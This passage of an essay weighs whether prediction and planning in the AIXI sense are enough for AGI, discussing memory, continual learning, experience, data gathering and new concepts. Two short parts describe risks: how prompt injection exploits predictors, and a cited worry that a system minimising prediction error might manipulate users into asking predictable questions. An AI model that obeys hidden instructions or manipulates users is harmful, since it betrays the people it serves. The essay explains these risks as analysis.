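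*Hand-built training tasks* may be supplying the generality. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Opus 5 improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 partly because Anthropic could train it on similar puzzles once the format was public. Anthropic has not explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It wrote out the hidden rules of one familiar kind of game before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had described a similar problem as knowledge-dependent overfitting, where models reason well mainly in areas their training covered.

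People also learn from exercises written by others, so the use of such tasks doesn't refute the practical claim. How far a skill transfers beyond those tasks matters more. In an early experiment with ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, with a harness made by hand for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's results on non-public games are much better, but no company has published a list of what its model practised on, so outsiders can't measure how far Astra had to generalise.

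## What do researchers say is still missing?

Researchers often say AGI still needs memory, along with goals, experience, efficient learning and the ability to form new concepts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when extra software preserved its memory between moves. Even Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, report a fairly broad consensus that large-scale pretraining followed by fine-tuning won't reach human-level AGI by itself.

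We can sort these proposals by asking whether AIXI would have the ability that current systems lack. If it would, the ability isn't a third ingredient, and current systems lack it because of how their builders have approximated prediction and planning. If it wouldn't, compression and sequential decision making are not enough even in principle.

### Learning that continues after training

Legg told Patel in 2023 that language models lack *episodic memory*, in which the human hippocampus stores a specific event after a single exposure. In people, this sits between working memory and the cortex, which learns general patterns slowly. Legg compared a model's context window, the text it can take in at one time, to working memory, and its weights to the cortex. He thought it made sense for the brain to handle episodic memory separately, because storing one fact quickly and extracting deep patterns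 slowly are different problems with conflicting demands. He did not consider the gap a fundamental limit.

Hassabis gave a similar list in January 2026, in a podcast interview quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. He said AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" in areas such as continual learning, memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. He wanted a memory that keeps only what matters, as the brain's does. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* also lists consistency as missing, because models can still fail at elementary tasks when someone words a question slightly differently.

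AIXI has all of this, since it uses its complete history in every cycle and plans as far ahead as its horizon allows. It doesn't need to select which events to remember, because it can store everything. Genewein and colleagues add that comparing AIXI with a finished language model is a mistake. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a network together with its training procedure, evaluated over its whole lifetime, and most language models stop learning once they are deployed.

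Simply continuing the training causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Suppose a network predicts how many coffees a customer will order as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is always 1 and $x_2$ is 1 for Ann and 0 for everyone else. Everyone so far has ordered one coffee, so $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Then Ann orders three. The error is 2, and ordinary training changes each weight by the error times its input times a step size. With a step size of 1/2, both weights rise by 1, so the network correctly predicts three for Ann but now predicts two for everyone else. With a step size of 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the weights become 1 and 2, and both predictions are right.

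Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His remedy is to have networks learn a separate step size for every weight. He also proposes a remedy for networks that lose the ability to learn at all. A network starts with random weights, and training gradually reduces their variety. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton and his colleagues reported that an ordinary network's accuracy at telling two kinds of image apart fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Their algorithm, continual backprop, regularly replaces little-used units with new random ones.

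Others have tried changing less of the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts by updating only the few memory slots that those facts used most. Its score on questions about older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training changed every weight. The coding company Cursor updates some of its models with data pooled from many users. Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Sutton, objects that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else.

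By the standard set at the start, these remedies count against the practical claim because people had to design them. Javed doesn't think his and Sutton's methods would work on an existing model. Developers would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else. Oak Lab hopes to build such a system in the next couple of years but hasn't yet tested its methods at that scale.

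### Goals and experience

Sutton considers the fluency of language models a great scientific breakthrough but thinks it makes up only about a quarter of intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that predicting the next token is not a real goal because it doesn't involve changing the world. He also said that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen.

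This is a good objection to prediction alone, and Hutter's theory already addresses it by giving AIXI a reward and a planner. The lack of a goal can also make a predictor unsafe to rely on. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page. Genewein and colleagues suggest that any optimal predictor may be vulnerable to this if its training data switches between kinds of text without warning. Such a predictor has to adjust its predictions at any sign that a different kind of text has begun, and an attacker can fake that sign. Better prediction would not remove the weakness. An ideal planner would treat the hidden instruction as another observation and follow it only if it expected more reward from doing so.

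Sutton and Javed's case for learning from experience is based on the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Any agent's model must therefore be a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in.

For example, suppose an agent has room to store only one probability. It watches a coin that lands heads 90% of the time for several thousand flips, then 10% of the time for several thousand more, and keeps alternating. The best fixed probability is 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per flip. If the agent keeps updating its probability, it soon assigns about 0.9 to the more likely side after each switch, and its loss falls to about 0.47 bits per flip. Continual learning helps here because the agent is too small to store both probabilities. A larger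 agent could store both and work out which one applied, so it could do as well without changing its weights.

AIXI's model class includes every computable world, so the hypothesis is about systems that people can build. The one exception is the presence of other agents as complex as AIXI, which causes the grain-of-truth problem described earlier.

Sutton thinks using synthetic data as a substitute for experience is "a big mistake". Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could generate the right training data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need the experts. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that newer self-driving car companies had successfully trained mostly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them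 whenever they failed to match the road. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and make the corrections itself.

Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about generated data. They point to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. A program selected examples from the agent's own simulated interactions, and the agent improved by minimising its log loss on them. So people don't have to choose every example, though they still had to write the program that generated the tasks.

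Silver has reached conclusions close to Sutton's. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. In their 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience", the two predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from the results of their actions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, these agents would adapt over months or years and use world models to predict what their actions will lead to. Silver left Google DeepMind in late 2025 to found Ineffable Intelligence.

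An agent that predicts the results of its actions, plans with those predictions and learns from reward is very close to AIXI. Silver and Sutton reject pretraining on human text as the main source of ability. Hutter's theory never required such pretraining, so their disagreement is with Legg's view that language models are a good approximation to the ideal predictor.

Sutton also told Huang that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered for itself. Without that qualification, the claim would be wrong, because MC-AIXI-CTW and MuZero, both of which Silver helped build, learn a model and plan with it. People can plan a trip to another city in terms of flights and taxis without considering each muscle movement, while most learned models predict only the next moment. AIXI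 doesn't need such abstractions because it can search every sequence of individual actions, but a real planner may need them to finish its search.

### Choosing which data to gather

A compressor is given its data by someone else. An ideal compressor finds every regularity in that data, but it can't find what the data leave out, and it can't learn where to look by compressing further.

Suppose a heater's dial has 1,024 settings, and the heater is on at and above some unknown setting. Someone records whether the heater is on at randomly chosen settings. To identify the switching point, the recording has to include both the first setting at which the heater is on and the one just below it, which takes about 1,500 readings on average. An agent that can turn the dial can try the middle setting, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, and find the point in ten readings. Even an ideal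 compressor, which would extract all the information in the recording, would need about 150 times as many readings as the agent.

Learners have to get some data from their own experience. Javed points out that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. So each speaker has to discover the right movements by trying them.

Log loss is a poor guide to what an agent should look at. Suppose an agent needs to know which of two equally likely doors is the way out. It can look at a blank wall, at a screen that shows a random 0 or 1, or at a note that names the right door. The wall is perfectly predictable, so it gives a log loss of 0. The screen and the note each give a log loss of 1 bit. An agent that wants the lowest log loss will stare at the wall, while one that seeks surprise will be as happy with the random screen as with the note. The quantity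 that distinguishes them is *information gain*, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty:

$$\text{gain}(a) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_o\big[H(\theta \mid o, a)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the location of the exit, $a$ is where the agent chooses to look, $o$ is what it sees there, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The gain is 0 for the wall and the screen, and 1 for the note.

Genewein and colleagues warn that a question-answering system whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an incentive to make the future easier to predict. It might, for instance, manipulate its users into asking more predictable questions. Giving a predictor control over its own data can therefore make it less useful if its only goal is still to minimise log loss.

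Information gain isn't quite the right goal either, because an agent pursuing it could spend all its time counting blades of grass. AIXI reads the note if knowing the way out is worth the time, and ignores facts that won't help it earn reward. As shown earlier, AIXI can stop exploring too soon, but agents with the same beliefs and a different rule for acting can avoid this. The need to gather data therefore shows that intelligence isn't compression alone, but it doesn't require a third part, because choosing what to observe is a sequential decision.

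Today's systems gather some of their own experience, as when a model explores an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game. But people still choose most of what a model trains on, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question when experience gathered by others is enough for a system to learn to plan and act.

### Skill and what it costs

Chollet objects to judging a system by its skill without considering how it acquired that skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Without its weights for different tasks and training histories, his formula averages

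$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* depends on how much the shortest program that does best on the training examples helps to solve the test. It is 0 if that program also solves the test and 1 if the program doesn't help at all.

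Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.9. The first scores 2.5 and the second scores 0.5. A vast table of stored answers would count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition, but it scores badly on this measure because all its skill comes from its priors.

Chollet also uses the formula to explain why he denies that intelligence is compression. A system that always chooses the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with a generalisation difficulty of zero. The future may differ from the past, so an intelligent system has to allow for possibilities beyond those needed to explain its data.

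For example, if a robot has only encountered doors that open with a push, "push" is the shortest rule that fits its experience. If it discards every other rule, it will get stuck at the first door it has to pull. Solomonoff's predictor also gives "push" the most weight, but it keeps "push, unless there is a handle" in its average and shifts weight to that rule when pushing fails. Chollet has a good argument against settling on one shortest explanation, but an ideal predictor never does that.

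The ideal predictor also learns efficiently. Genewein and colleagues note that Solomonoff induction makes the best use of data on average over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. Chollet's formula doesn't count computation, so AIXI's unlimited search wouldn't lower its score. He would penalize a reference machine fitted to the human world, since the fitting is a kind of prior knowledge. But AIXI can start with a plain machine and still use its experience well, though it would have to learn things about the human world that a fitted machine would supply.

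Real networks are much further from this ideal. In November 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he said today's models are more like the first. They train on so many similar problems that their high scores are weak evidence of how well they will do elsewhere.

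Part of the difference could come from evolution, which gave people useful priors. Sutskever accepted this explanation for vision and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little experience, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. He took this as a sign that people may have a better way of learning.

His remarks are in tension with his 2023 argument that training a large network is a practical search for short programs. If the search usually succeeded, the networks should generalise well. Their poor generalisation suggests that the search often finds a program much longer than the shortest one, which would be a fault in the approximation and not in the theory.

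Sutskever spoke before GPT-6 Astra completed most of ARC-AGI-3's levels in fewer actions than a typical person needs. Within a single game, that is very efficient learning. But Chollet's measure also counts against Astra any relevant knowledge it brought to the game, and outsiders can't measure that knowledge. The result weakens the claim that models can't learn quickly in a new setting, but leaves open whether they can become that good without far more training than a person gets.

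### New concepts

Current models may also be unable to go beyond the concepts people already have. Genewein and colleagues discuss this hypothesis, called the "abstraction barrier", which their co-author Alexander Lerchner put forward. Current models learn mostly from words and symbols that people have produced, so they inherit concepts such as force and causality without having to discover them.

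Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as many tokens as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

This mixes up two possible reasons for failure, that the model might be unable to form the concepts or that the text might not contain enough evidence for them. General relativity explains a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers did not notice until the nineteenth century. Even an ideal predictor that had read everything written before Newton might have had no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to many others, and would have needed an agent to take measurements.

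Hassabis has proposed a better test, in which an AI gets the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and has to come up with general relativity. We know that information was sufficient because Einstein succeeded. Hassabis said in 2025 that the AI systems of the time clearly could not do it.

AIXI would not face this barrier in its ordinary form. It learns from its own observations, and its hypotheses cover every computable environment, whatever concepts people would need to describe it. If a short program based on a new law of nature predicts those observations best, AIXI will give that program more weight without needing a name for the law or a separate idea of it.

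Lerchner's own argument is stronger. As the report describes it, he holds that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because an agent with experiences has to connect symbols to physical reality. If that means a computer would make worse predictions, the argument conflicts with Solomonoff's theorem, at least in a world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. If it means the computer would predict correctly without really having the concept, the machine could still do what people do, which is all that Legg's definition of AGI requires. To object in principle, someone would need to give an example of a task that people can do and AIXI couldn't.

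Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including automated proofs of new theorems, mainly in the first two of the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, *exploratory* creativity finds something new within an existing set of ideas, and *transformative* creativity produces a new way of thinking. AlphaGo's 37th move was exploratory, since Go and its rules already existed. The report also says that OpenAI's systems have generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. These may be important discoveries, but a new theorem doesn't necessarily require a new concept.

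If new concepts have to come from raw observations, progress will also depend on how fast experiments can run. A model could generate a thousand possible biological mechanisms in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow to learn which were real. Better predictions could help them choose which experiments to run, but the cells would still take as long to grow.

Transformative creativity is a very high standard for AGI, since few people ever invent a new branch of physics. Legg requires new scientific theories only of "full AGI", not of "minimal AGI". People much more often form concepts that are new only to themselves. Children do this, as does an athlete who, in Javed's example, invents a private term for one part of a movement.

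Genewein returned to these limits in an essay that IT之家's *成本狂降至 100 万分之一* dates to 19 November 2026. According to the Russian press account *Что будет после AGI*, he listed continual learning, world models, decision-making and the creation of fundamentally new concepts as weaknesses of current models. He added that scientists disagree about whether existing architectures can overcome these weaknesses with further development or whether new approaches are needed.

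The report by Genewein and colleagues makes much the same argument as Legg did in 2023, but more cautiously. It calls the theoretical case for taking the current approach beyond AGI neither complete nor conclusive. Most of the faults it discusses have become less serious with newer models, and developers may be able to fix the rest by adding components. A fault that made it wrong to train on large collections of existing data at all would most damage Legg's practical claim. The report names several candidates, including prompt injection, self-delusion and the abstraction barrier, and does not rule out that one of them is such a fault.
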